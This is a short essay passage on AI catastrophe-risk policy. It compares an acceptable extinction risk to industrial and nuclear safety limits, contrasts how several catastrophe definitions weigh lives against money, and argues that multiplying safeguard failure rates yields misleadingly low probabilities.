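Suppose an executive would accept a 1% chance of human extinction over the next ten years in return for advanced AI. That is about 1 in 1,000 per year, and because extinction kills everyone, each person on Earth faces at least that risk. Britain sets the same figure as the upper limit for workers in large industrial plants. The American limit for people living near a reactor is about 2,000 times stricter. This comparison requires no accident record or agreed forecast, because it concerns only the risk the executive would accept. It also doesn't depend on whether disasters that kill many people at once deserve a stricter limit, because it compares the risk to one person.

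The executive could reply that AI would bring much larger benefits than a reactor, and that may be true. But a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives a year. About 60 million people die each year, so AI would have to prevent more than an eighth of all deaths to offset that loss, without counting the future generations that extinction would prevent. Zamalloa-Chion rejects this kind of trade because humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon would disagree, but both sides could at least debate the same quantities.

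Comparing rough numbers can also reveal inconsistencies between definitions of catastrophe. The Californian law lists 50 deaths or serious injuries alongside $1 billion in damage, or $20 million per person. xAI's definition lists 100 deaths alongside $1 billion, or $10 million per death. OpenAI's lists thousands of deaths alongside hundreds of billions of dollars, or roughly $100 million per death. A company that used these definitions to choose safeguards would weigh lives against property very differently depending on which one it followed, although none was written to put a price on a life.

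A rough number is much less useful as a test that a developer has to pass. Zamalloa-Chion fears that regulators will ask for "fake low probabilities" and that AI companies will produce clever arguments for a 1 in 10 billion chance of doom. A developer could easily reach that figure by listing five safeguards, assuming that each fails once in 100 attempts, and multiplying the probabilities. If one trick defeats all five safeguards once in 1,000 attempts, the true figure is at least 10 million times higher.
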